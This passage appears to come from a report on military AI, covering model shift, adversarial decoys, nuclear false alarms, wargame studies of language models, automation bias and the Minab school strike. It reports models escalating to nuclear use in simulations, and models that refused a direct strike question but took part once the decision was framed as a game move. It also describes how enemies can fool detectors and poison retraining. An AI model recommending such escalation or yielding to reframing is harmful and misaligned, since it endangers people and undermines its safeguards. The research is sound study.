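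A list can't cover everything, so engineers also compare each new input with the training data. An image model turns each picture into a list of numbers, *z*, that summarises its features. If the training pictures have average μ and covariance Σ, which records how the features vary together, one common measure of a new picture's distance from them is

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The covariance matters because a picture can be unusual even when each part of it is common. Snow and palm trees may both appear often in the training data but never together, so a picture of palm trees in snow will have a large *d*. Engineers choose a threshold, perhaps the distance that only 5 percent of ordinary pictures exceed, and have a person look at any picture beyond it.

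A single picture beyond the threshold is weak evidence of change, since one ordinary picture in twenty will also exceed it, but a batch is more informative. Among 400 unrelated ordinary pictures, about 20 should exceed the threshold, give or take four or five, so if 48 do, something has changed. Snow across a whole region is therefore fairly easy to detect, while one strangely modified tank is hard to detect. A shared platform also has an advantage, because it can gather 400 pictures from many units in an hour, while a single company might need a week.

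A model may still correctly label an input far from its training data, such as a truck freshly painted red. Missing a wrong label because the input looks familiar is more dangerous than flagging a right one because it looks unfamiliar. If a building's use changes but its appearance hardly does, as may have happened with the school at Minab, its image stays well inside the threshold. No comparison of images will then raise an alarm, so somebody has to find out what the building is used for now.

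A model's confidence score is a poor substitute for these checks. A standard image model, like the classifier of enemy behaviour described earlier, has no label for "none of these", so it may classify a farm machine as a tank with 90 percent confidence.

### Correcting the confidence and retraining the model

Once a staff knows that a model has become overconfident, it can often correct the stated confidence without changing the model. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a number *T*:

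ln[p′ / (1 − p′)] = (1/T) × ln[p / (1 − p)].

Here *p* is the original confidence in a yes-or-no answer and *p′* the corrected one. If the model is right only 60 percent of the time when its confidence is 90 percent, a *T* of about 5.4 lowers that confidence to 60 percent. Fusion software will then give the model less weight. But the correction shrinks every score by the same rule, so the model still makes the same mistakes and ranks cases in the same order.

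Staff have to choose *T* using cases from the new conditions whose true answers they know, because a value that works in the desert may be useless in snow. In principle, about 400 randomly chosen, checked cases are enough to measure accuracy to within five percentage points 95% of the time, whereas training one Maven algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images. A unit could therefore learn that its model is failing long before it had enough data to fix the model.

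When only the frequency of each kind of object has changed, the correction is even easier. The truck detector described earlier was right about 95 percent of the time when half the trucks were military, which means odds of 18 to 1. In the city, where the odds that any truck is military are 1 to 99, the corrected odds are 18 to 99, or a probability of about 15 percent. The staff needs only an estimate of the share of trucks in the city that are military, but if that estimate is bad, the correction will be wrong too.

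Of these remedies, only retraining can make the model better at recognising things. It needs labelled data, which Maven's developers found harder to obtain than the algorithms. Some volunteers from the armed services wrote expletives on early images out of boredom, and the volunteers' labels were so inconsistent that the team turned to companies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

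A retrained model can also become worse at what it used to do well. If developers train it heavily on snow, its performance in the desert may fall, and they will notice only if they rerun a desert test set after every update. Maven had more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021 and 2022, and the team chose about two dozen of them for Ukraine, which suggests that few suited any one place.

### When an enemy chooses the shift

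Unlike the weather, an enemy will search for a model's weak points. Suppose a detector fails on one in every 100 camouflage patterns. If drivers choose patterns at random, it misses 1 percent of vehicles. But an enemy who can test patterns on a copy of the detector, or on a similar commercial model, will find one that works after about 100 attempts on average. If the enemy then paints every vehicle with that pattern, the detector will miss nearly all of them.

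Ordinary testing estimates an average error, E[L(f(x), y)], where *f* is the model and *L* is the loss when its answer differs from the truth, *y*. Against a capable enemy the relevant quantity is closer to

E[max L(f(x + δ), y)],

where the maximum covers every change δ, such as paint, netting or a false signal, that the enemy can afford. An excellent average says almost nothing about this maximum. The Air Force recogniser is an example of a model with a large weakness, and an enemy who knew about it would have arranged for the sensor to see missiles from above.

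A deceiver also has reason to make false inputs look normal. A good decoy tank should produce a picture close to the training data, so the distance check that catches snow will not flag it. Retraining corrects for natural shift but can make a model easier to deceive. If analysts in 2022 had mistaken a hundred inflatable tanks for real ones, the next model would have learned to identify inflatable tanks as real. CSET lists deception among the reasons military data is skewed. The usual protection is a test set of cases that people have confirmed independently and that developers never use for training.

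### Whether one large system makes shift worse

Maven at US Central Command drew on 179 data feeds in 2024. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of being abnormal on a given day, because of weather, a fault or a changed format, and that the feeds are independent. The chance that at least one is abnormal is

1 − 0.99¹⁷⁹ ≈ 0.83.

On an average day, 1.8 feeds would be abnormal, so a platform this large rarely works under exactly the conditions its developers tested. Developers should design it to handle abnormal feeds.

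The system would produce wrong targets on 83 percent of days only if every answer needed all 179 feeds to be normal. A particular detection may depend on five feeds, and the chance that at least one of those is abnormal is about 5 percent. Even then, the other four may outweigh it, or the abnormality may not affect the answer. If monitors caught nine in ten abnormal feeds, the chance that at least one of the 179 was abnormal and undetected would fall to about 16 percent.

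Sending the same 179 feeds to nine separate programs would not reduce the number of abnormal ones, which would still average 1.8 a day. On a shared platform, an abnormal feed may affect many users, but they can also see it alongside other feeds that contradict it.

The assumption that feeds become abnormal independently is doubtful in both arrangements, because a snowstorm or widespread jamming would disturb dozens of them at once. If the average stays at 1 percent, days with at least one abnormal feed are rarer, but the bad days are much worse because few normal feeds remain to outweigh the abnormal ones.

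*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023) warns that testers must account for effects that cascade from one AI system to another. For example, suppose three tools in a row identify an object, choose a weapon and write a plan, and each is right 90 percent of the time if the previous step was right. The whole chain succeeds about 73 percent of the time. If snow cuts the first tool's accuracy to 30 percent, the chain's success rate drops to 24 percent. A monitor on the second and third tools' inputs would find nothing unusual, because those tools receive only the word "tank", which is familiar to them. The first tool therefore has to send a warning with its label, such as a note that the image was far from the training data.

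Pooling data can also make it less likely that a model will meet conditions missing from its training data. A programme that collects from every command can train a model for snow, which a unit that has served only in the desert can't do alone. Manson describes how Maven's team won permission to use video from helicopters and other sources that had belonged to separate groups. When the team tried to build a submarine detector, it discovered that the hard drives on the Navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after each mission. The Navy resisted at first but eventually supplied the data, and the team added images from port cameras, destroyers and buoys. Separate programmes would have struggled to assemble that collection.

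Pooled military data comes mostly from places where the military has already operated, so a model's overall test score can hide poor performance elsewhere. If 95 percent of a test set shows desert and 5 percent snow, a model that scores 90 percent in the desert and 30 percent in snow will score 87 percent overall. An officer who sees only the overall score might send the model to Norway without knowing that it does badly in snow. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, find a similar fault in the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technical readiness. A system can reach level 7 with a prototype that works in one realistic setting and still fail on inputs outside its training data. Browne and Bailey call for stress tests across many conditions, and for checks on whether the data suits the mission and whether anyone has a way to update the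 model.

Central management makes some of this easier, since one office can test a model in twenty climates and publish the results for every user. But it can't know what conditions each unit will face next month. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle network programmes, suggests in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that the service should start with narrow uses, where operators still have a good sense of what the answer should be. CSET proposes that each unit renew its certification regularly and send its performance figures to the data scientists. A battalion in the Arctic could then report that its detector had started to miss vehicles, and the central office could warn every other unit operating in snow.

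## Warning and forecasting in crises

Armies photograph thousands of vehicles and people later check some of the labels, so a central office can learn that a detector fails in snow. International crises provide far fewer cases to learn from. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 at which duty officers discussed sensor readings that might have meant a missile attack on North America. None of the readings came from an attack. A model trained on those cases could be right every time by answering "no attack", and nobody would know whether it could recognise a real attack.

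When attacks are rare, most alarms can also be false, as they were for the truck detector in a mostly civilian city. Suppose a warning system catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a surprise attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about 1 percent of the system's alarms are real. In a severe crisis the chance might be one in a thousand, and about 91 percent of alarms would be real. How likely an alarm is to be real therefore depends mostly on the chance of an attack, which staff have to guess because there have been too few crises to estimate it from.

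Past crises are also a poor guide to the next one. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, points out that when China held exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, the same ships and aircraft could have meant a political signal, coercion or preparation for war.

People also react to warnings. If a forecast of invasion leads a government to reinforce its border and no invasion follows, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have prevented the attack. Either way, the recorded outcome is "no invasion", and a model trained on that record may learn that the warning signs were harmless.

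### A test program and a 46-cent chip

The closest historical parallel to a fused platform in a crisis is probably the missile warning system of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command. In the 1970s NORAD linked its radars and satellites through computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The computers sent warnings to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based nuclear missiles. They ran fixed programs and did not use machine learning.

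Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at several command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that it looked like a real attack, and that it did not look like a local fault because it appeared in several places at once. But every screen showed output from the same computers. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), a report by Congress's auditors, traced the alarm to test data that had got into the live system.

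Senior officers held an emergency conference and missile crews received a preliminary warning. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. The MIT researcher Forden recounts in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that officers then checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar stations, and cancelled the alert because neither showed an attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, they took six minutes to reach that decision. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). After the alarm it got a separate test site, which cost $16 million.

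The next serious alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines. The count soon jumped to 200. SAC phoned NORAD, whose officers saw nothing. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, and within two minutes had ordered crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes what followed. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screens showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screens also began to show an attack, and soon listed 220 missiles as already landed.

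The numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts. The officers also had better evidence, because the satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to each command post as well as through NORAD, and the direct readings showed no missiles. All the command posts concluded within minutes that the warning was false, and NORAD's commander confirmed it. An airborne command post in the Pacific still took off after that confirmation because the emergency procedure was already running. SAC's crews stood down 33 minutes after the first false display.

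The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending out messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending. Engineers added a software check, but when NORAD tried to reproduce the fault on 6 June, the check missed it and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software from the main one, unlike the backup on the Ariane 5 rocket.

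### Five missiles in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarms. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the early-warning bunker south of Moscow, had been taught to expect a huge American strike and reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, although it could not have detected real missiles until minutes later.

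Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. Chatham House argues that this prevented a possible preliminary command, which would have readied the launch system for an order from the leadership. The preliminary command would not have launched anything by itself, and Soviet forces were designed mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate. The popular claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war is therefore probably too strong.

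Petrov's main argument also depended on the false attack being small. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of missiles. The false attack of 1979 looked like the one officers expected, so if they had reasoned as Petrov did, they would have believed it. Sensor data that had not passed through the faulty computers showed that both American alarms were false, and this check did not depend on what the false attack looked like.

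### What the false alarms can still show

These cases show what people need in order to overrule a central system, though not how often a learned model would raise a false alarm. In the earlier example, a second alarm from an independent system with the same error rates would raise the peacetime chance of a real attack from 1 percent to about 99 percent, while a copy of the first alarm would not change it. A modern platform that merged satellite and radar data into one probability of attack would still need to display the separate readings, or its users would lose the kind of evidence that people used to dismiss the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

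The false alarms are also a small sample, and their timing was lucky. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues, in the National Security Archive's summary, that officers might have launched bombers or worse if a Soviet missile test had coincided with a false alarm, or if relations with Moscow had been at breaking point. Basic probability supports his argument, because an alarm deserves more belief during a crisis, when an attack is more likely. A false alarm is therefore most convincing when it is most dangerous. The repairs did not end the problem, since GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events had not stopped.

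Four Air Force commands shared the management of the warning system, and Senators Hart and Goldwater recommended centralising control of its resources under one commander. But they wanted the people who judge whether an attack is under way to remain separate from those who respond to it.

GAO blamed delays in NORAD's computer programme both on scattered management, with eight contractors under four offices, and on an order from above to use the military's standard computers, which were too weak for the job. It blamed the false alarms on procedures and missing software checks.

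### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can't test language models in real nuclear crises, so they use games and written scenarios. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which eight AI agents each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a war. All five models tested escalated early, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

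Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a richer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each player predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

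| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14%, both through accidents |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so a single case moves its percentage by about seven points. Some patterns are clearer than the exact rates. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

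Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in all eight of its appearances with a deadline and in one of its six open-ended ones. Payne cautions that the effect of deadlines is hard to isolate because they belonged to particular scenarios. With a deadline, the model was told that it would soon lose for good, but it had no less time to think.

A much larger test produced far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and asked every version of each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

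Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in this test, whereas its predecessor used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of its 14 appearances in Payne's games. Part of the gap arises because each game gave the model many chances to use them. Games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2 percent chance of nuclear use on each turn would add up to about 28 percent over a game. The rest must come from differences in the models, the scenarios or the format, and nobody has separated their effects.

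### From a game to a commander's staff

The format of a question can affect whether a model answers it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. The experiment then varied only the language of the prompt, and according to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

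Games also reward different behaviour than advising does. Each of Payne's games had a winner, which may have made concessions look like losing moves. A real staff would more likely ask a model to summarise reports or compare options, and could ask for something that isn't on a list. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the topics tested, the models' alternatives mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

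Neither Payne nor Jensen's team gave the same problems to human experts, so their rates can't show whether the models are more warlike than people. A 2024 wargame about a US–China crisis compared the two and found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Companies have since released newer models, which may be better or worse advisers.

The models' inconsistency is the finding most likely to matter in practice. All five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five, two headquarters that ask it the same question will get conflicting advice 48 percent of the time. A staff that asks only once will not know that the advice varies. Sharing one model therefore doesn't guarantee consistent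 advice, though it may give every headquarters the same general leaning.

The answers also depended on which country the model advised. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear threats or use was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. An American staff using such a model to forecast North Korea's next move might therefore get a more alarming answer than it would for another country. Jensen and colleagues note that some differences may reflect real doctrine, and their test has no correct answers to check against.

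### Google Flu Trends and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Disease forecasters face some of the same difficulties, but they find out within weeks whether they were right. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. It was meant to be faster than the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which arrived a week or two late. It largely missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and in early 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's.

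David Lazer and colleagues examined the failure in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014). From August 2011 the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Google had searched 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points, so some terms were likely to match only because they peaked at the same time of year as flu. Google had also changed its search engine in ways that may have prompted more health searches, and news about flu may have led healthy people to look up symptoms. A simple projection from the CDC's older figures had 36 percent less error than Google's model, and a combination of the two had 52 percent less, so the search data was useful when corrected with the CDC's figures.

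The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which began in April 2020, collected forecasts from more than 90 research groups in a common format and published a combined forecast every week. The Hub collected and scored the forecasts centrally, but each team chose its own data and methods. Estee Cramer and colleagues (2022) compared how accurately 27 of the models forecast deaths up to October 2021. Only two-thirds beat a simple baseline that assumed no change, while the combined forecast was the most consistently accurate.

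Forecasts of COVID-19 cases were much less reliable when the epidemic changed direction. Velma Lopez and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million of these forecasts from 24 teams. Ranges that should have contained the true number 95 percent of the time did so less than half the time while the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing. Most teams were learning from the same recent case counts, so different methods could miss the same change in direction. A vote between models has a similar weakness when all of them do badly in fog.

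The two projects can't be compared fairly, because they dealt with different diseases and Google was estimating the present rather than the future. But the Hub shows that an organisation can centralise the collection of forecasts without making everyone use one model. An intelligence service could copy it by asking several agencies and software teams for probabilities in a common format. To score those forecasts, the service would need frequent events, such as missile tests or troop movements, and forecasters who did well on these might not do as well at predicting a surprise attack.

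### Whether faster warning buys time

Early warning has often given leaders more time. American radars of the early 1960s could give about 15 minutes' notice of a Soviet missile attack, and the satellites that followed gave 25 to 30, though missiles launched from submarines left less time. Forden credits such satellites with a major role in avoiding nuclear war, because they could show officers that nothing had been launched. In 1983, however, Soviet satellites created a false alarm.

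The time left for judgement is roughly

time to impact − time to detect and process − time to respond.

If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and a government needs 10 minutes to carry out its response, a warning 15 minutes before impact leaves 5 minutes for judgement, while a warning 27 minutes before impact leaves 17. AI that cut the processing time would give leaders longer to judge, provided that the deadline for their decision stayed the same.

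However, governments do move deadlines. In the late 1970s, the United States added to its war plans the option of launching missiles while an attack was still on its way. According to the National Security Archive's account, the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair argues that this weakened the older safeguard of first confirming that the attack was real. Fast warning had made such a launch possible, but the option to launch so early used up the extra time that warning had provided.

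In his memoirs, the former CIA director Robert Gates recounts that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by phone at 3 a.m. that missiles were coming. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He waited for confirmation, and a call cancelling the alarm came one minute before he meant to wake Carter. Gates dates this to November 1979, but the alarm that month began later in the morning, so the call may have come in June 1980.

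A crisis can speed up even when leaders don't have to decide within a missile's flight time. RSIS argues that leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to decide what an event means, so faster warning may produce more precautions before anyone understands the situation. An opponent who sees extra ships or surveillance may take them for preparations to attack. In 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and raise their own alert level, and an official would not rule it out. RSIS recommends that leaders ask, before they act on a warning, whether others can see the response and whether it is reversible, though it accepts that delay is sometimes the greater risk.

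SAC's engine starts in 1980 show how a precaution can make it easier to wait. The bombers could escape quickly if the attack turned out to be real, and the crews could switch the engines off if it didn't. After the June alarms, SAC still changed its procedure so that, under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. This check probably used little of the warning time, because both sets of data were already on the same display.

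## Whether people catch the errors, in experiments and in war

SAC's officers could dismiss the false attack warning of June 1980 because they had a second set of readings that had not passed through the faulty computers. An officer who approves a target on a fused platform may see only what that platform displays. Governments still offer human review as the main safeguard against brittle models. Automation bias (the tendency to accept bad advice) and algorithm aversion (the tendency to reject good advice) both weaken that safeguard. Researchers have measured both, mostly with tasks much easier than judging a real target.

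### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with 7 or 10 seconds per picture and part of the aircraft hidden. In most test rounds, an adviser offered an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The researchers chose at random whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether its answer was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

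Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for those with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25 percent as background increased, and then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. If they are right, a short introductory course could make a staff officer trust AI more, and only longer training would make the officer more careful.

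The curve shows how often people switched, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it doesn't show who made the fewest mistakes. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the upper end of the curve is based on few people. People switched more in the harder rounds, which is a concern for war, where the evidence is often poor.

### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

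When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The study's headline figures are lower, at 3.9 and 9.0 percent, because they also include rounds in which the AI was right.

In both groups, the AI was right and people kept their own answer in about 45 percent of all these rounds. Kahn and colleagues class this as algorithm aversion, which probably overstates how much people distrusted the AI, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. A cadet who was right from the start had no reason to switch. Four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each should have produced about 524 rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 516. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge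 that they can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The cadets also responded to how the adviser was described. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when it was called "extensively tested" and in 4.6 percent when it was said to be still in testing, while the civilians' rate barely changed. The "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate, because the researchers had set its answers at random. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, but trusting such a description is sensible only if the tests resemble the conditions of use.

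The experiment can't show why the cadets did better. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but they were also better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice answers right, while the civilians got 52 percent, little better than guessing between two options. The civilians also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets may have taken it more seriously.

Surveys of military attitudes to AI are consistent with these results. Kahn and colleagues cite studies by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which some military respondents trusted AI in theory but were cautious about how it should be used. The West Point cadets were also both more excited about AI than the civilians and more worried about its dangers. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while among civilians agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points. Survey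 answers are weaker evidence than behaviour, however, and even the aircraft test had no real consequences.

### What the aircraft test leaves out

People make an error of commission when they act on a system's bad advice, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. The cadet experiment measured only errors of commission, but a targeting staff may be more prone to errors of omission, because its members may assume a record is sound when no warning appears.

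The cadets could also see the evidence they needed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets have the wrong label. Reviewers who accept 8 percent of wrong labels would let one or two through, and those who accept 18 percent would let three or four through. But if nothing on the screen shows that the labels are wrong, all 20 may get through, however well trained the reviewers are.

Participants also had to give their own answer before they saw the adviser's. On a platform such as Maven, the analyst usually sees the label from the start, so the experiment may underestimate automation bias in practice.

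A more accurate system can make reviewers worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of experiments by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 percent of cases and its reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, so 2 percent of cases end in a mistake. If developers cut the model's error rate to 2 percent and the reviewers relax and catch only 30 percent of errors, mistakes still fall to 1.4 percent of cases. But if snow then pushes the model's error rate back up to 10 percent before the reviewers notice, mistakes rise to 7 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent before the model was improved.

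### Two exercises at the Army War College

People planning with AI have more time than people identifying aircraft, but the first answer they see can still influence them. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises from July 2025 in which officers used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network.

In a game about the Pacific, one team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on the team's resources. The players didn't realise this until 30 minutes into the game, when one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." They had caught the error, but so late that they nearly lost. Wilcox and Metcalf call this anchoring, meaning that the first suggestion shaped all the later thinking.

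In the other exercise, student strategists prepared a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, but the lead instructor noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason about situations without precedent. The exercise is weak evidence for this because the students made the same omission, the scenario didn't mention Taiwan, and GPT-4o is well behind current models. The students also settled on a much less aggressive policy than Donovan first recommended, so its suggestion had not anchored them.

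Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and they give no comparison with a team that planned without AI. They advise staff to think about a problem before asking the model, and to see models fail in training before relying on them in operations. Thinking first would make real planning more like the aircraft test, in which people committed to an answer before they saw any advice.

### Patriot and Vincennes

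During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the losses to a chain of human and machine failures. The system misidentified the aircraft, and the units routinely left it on its automated settings.

Distrusting the machine can also be dangerous. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

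### How a school in Minab became a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during morning classes. The death toll is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, and Iranian state media report 182.

The Pentagon has not released its report on the strike, and no newer official account had appeared by November 2026. Most public information about events inside the military comes from unnamed officials. The changes to the site are better documented because commercial satellites photographed them. The Los Angeles Times and SAN describe most of these images, and Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) describes the last one.

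| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and a Revolutionary Guard naval base share one compound |
| 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance |
| 2017 | New dividing walls appear complete |
| 2018 | Bright walls, a football pitch and playground markings are visible |
| 2019 | An American analyst records changes in a tool not linked to the official database |
| After 2019 | Analysts review the building several more times, but nobody corrects the database |
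| December 2025 | Dozens of children are visible in the yard |
| February 2026 | The site enters Maven with its old military label |
| 28 February 2026 | The missiles hit the school |

The school had a website and was active on social media, according to Air Force Times. The American analyst had told one other person about the site, according to New York Times reporting cited by the Los Angeles Times.

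As the war approached, analysts had thousands of Iranian records to update and could not finish. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises CNN's report that the analysts started with mobile and more threatening targets and left many fixed sites for later. This order made sense for keeping locations current, since missile launchers move, but the use of a fixed site can also change. Much of the information on the opening targets, including the base beside the school, was more than ten years old.

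Central Command wanted to cripple the Revolutionary Guard's navy early. Its staff loaded the school into Maven as a naval facility, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Traditionally, analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders each help assess a target. Maven now sits between the original intelligence and the later reviews, and it has greatly shortened the work on target lists.

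Extra reviews add little protection if they all start from the same record. If four reviewers would each miss a wrong label half the time and they investigate independently, all four will miss about one wrong label in 16. If they all rely on the same false entry, they may all miss the error every time. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says the lawyers' review would not have exposed the error if it relied on the old classification. Air Force Times reports that Maven's language model also drafted legal justifications for strikes. A lawyer who started from such a draft would need to look beyond it to find a mistake in the underlying record.

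Civilian-protection staff might have provided a more independent check, but the Pentagon's cuts had left only one person on Central Command's team. ProPublica reports that Trump officials had also stalled a wider plan to prevent civilian deaths. Nobody from the team reviewed the school. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that this was partly because of the cuts and partly because the command had chosen not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory. They include mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, but it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about this site.

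There may also have been no review of the target between the missiles. Just Security describes three hits and reports that after the first, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second then struck. The Los Angeles Times counts two missiles. It is not known whether staff had programmed all of them in advance.

### Who was supposed to notice old data

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence, and investigators have not explained why. Palantir denies that it was responsible for this task. People familiar with the company's contracts told the Los Angeles Times that users' ideas about such software often differ from the contract.

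The company later added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. The function might have found the school if it had searched public maps or the analyst's tool, but it would have missed the error if it had checked the false record only against copies of that record.

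The staff's expectation is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that the official databases already carried such warnings and that senior commanders set them aside. According to Harici's summary of that report, a target could join the strike list only with a senior officer's approval. The warnings may not have carried over from the databases into Maven, in which case moving the data removed a safeguard. Or they may have carried over and reached the right people, but commanders overrode them before junior staff worked on the targets. No published account establishes which happened.

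The inquiry could probably answer this. An officer from outside Central Command led it and submitted a report in April 2026, but Central Command has not released it. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July the Pentagon had also not ordered the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which analysts re-examine all the intelligence on a strike. One of CNN's sources accused the Pentagon of "damage control". A US official said that the independent inquiry had replaced that stage and that the delay was due to failures that went back years. Separately, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

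### Too much fusion

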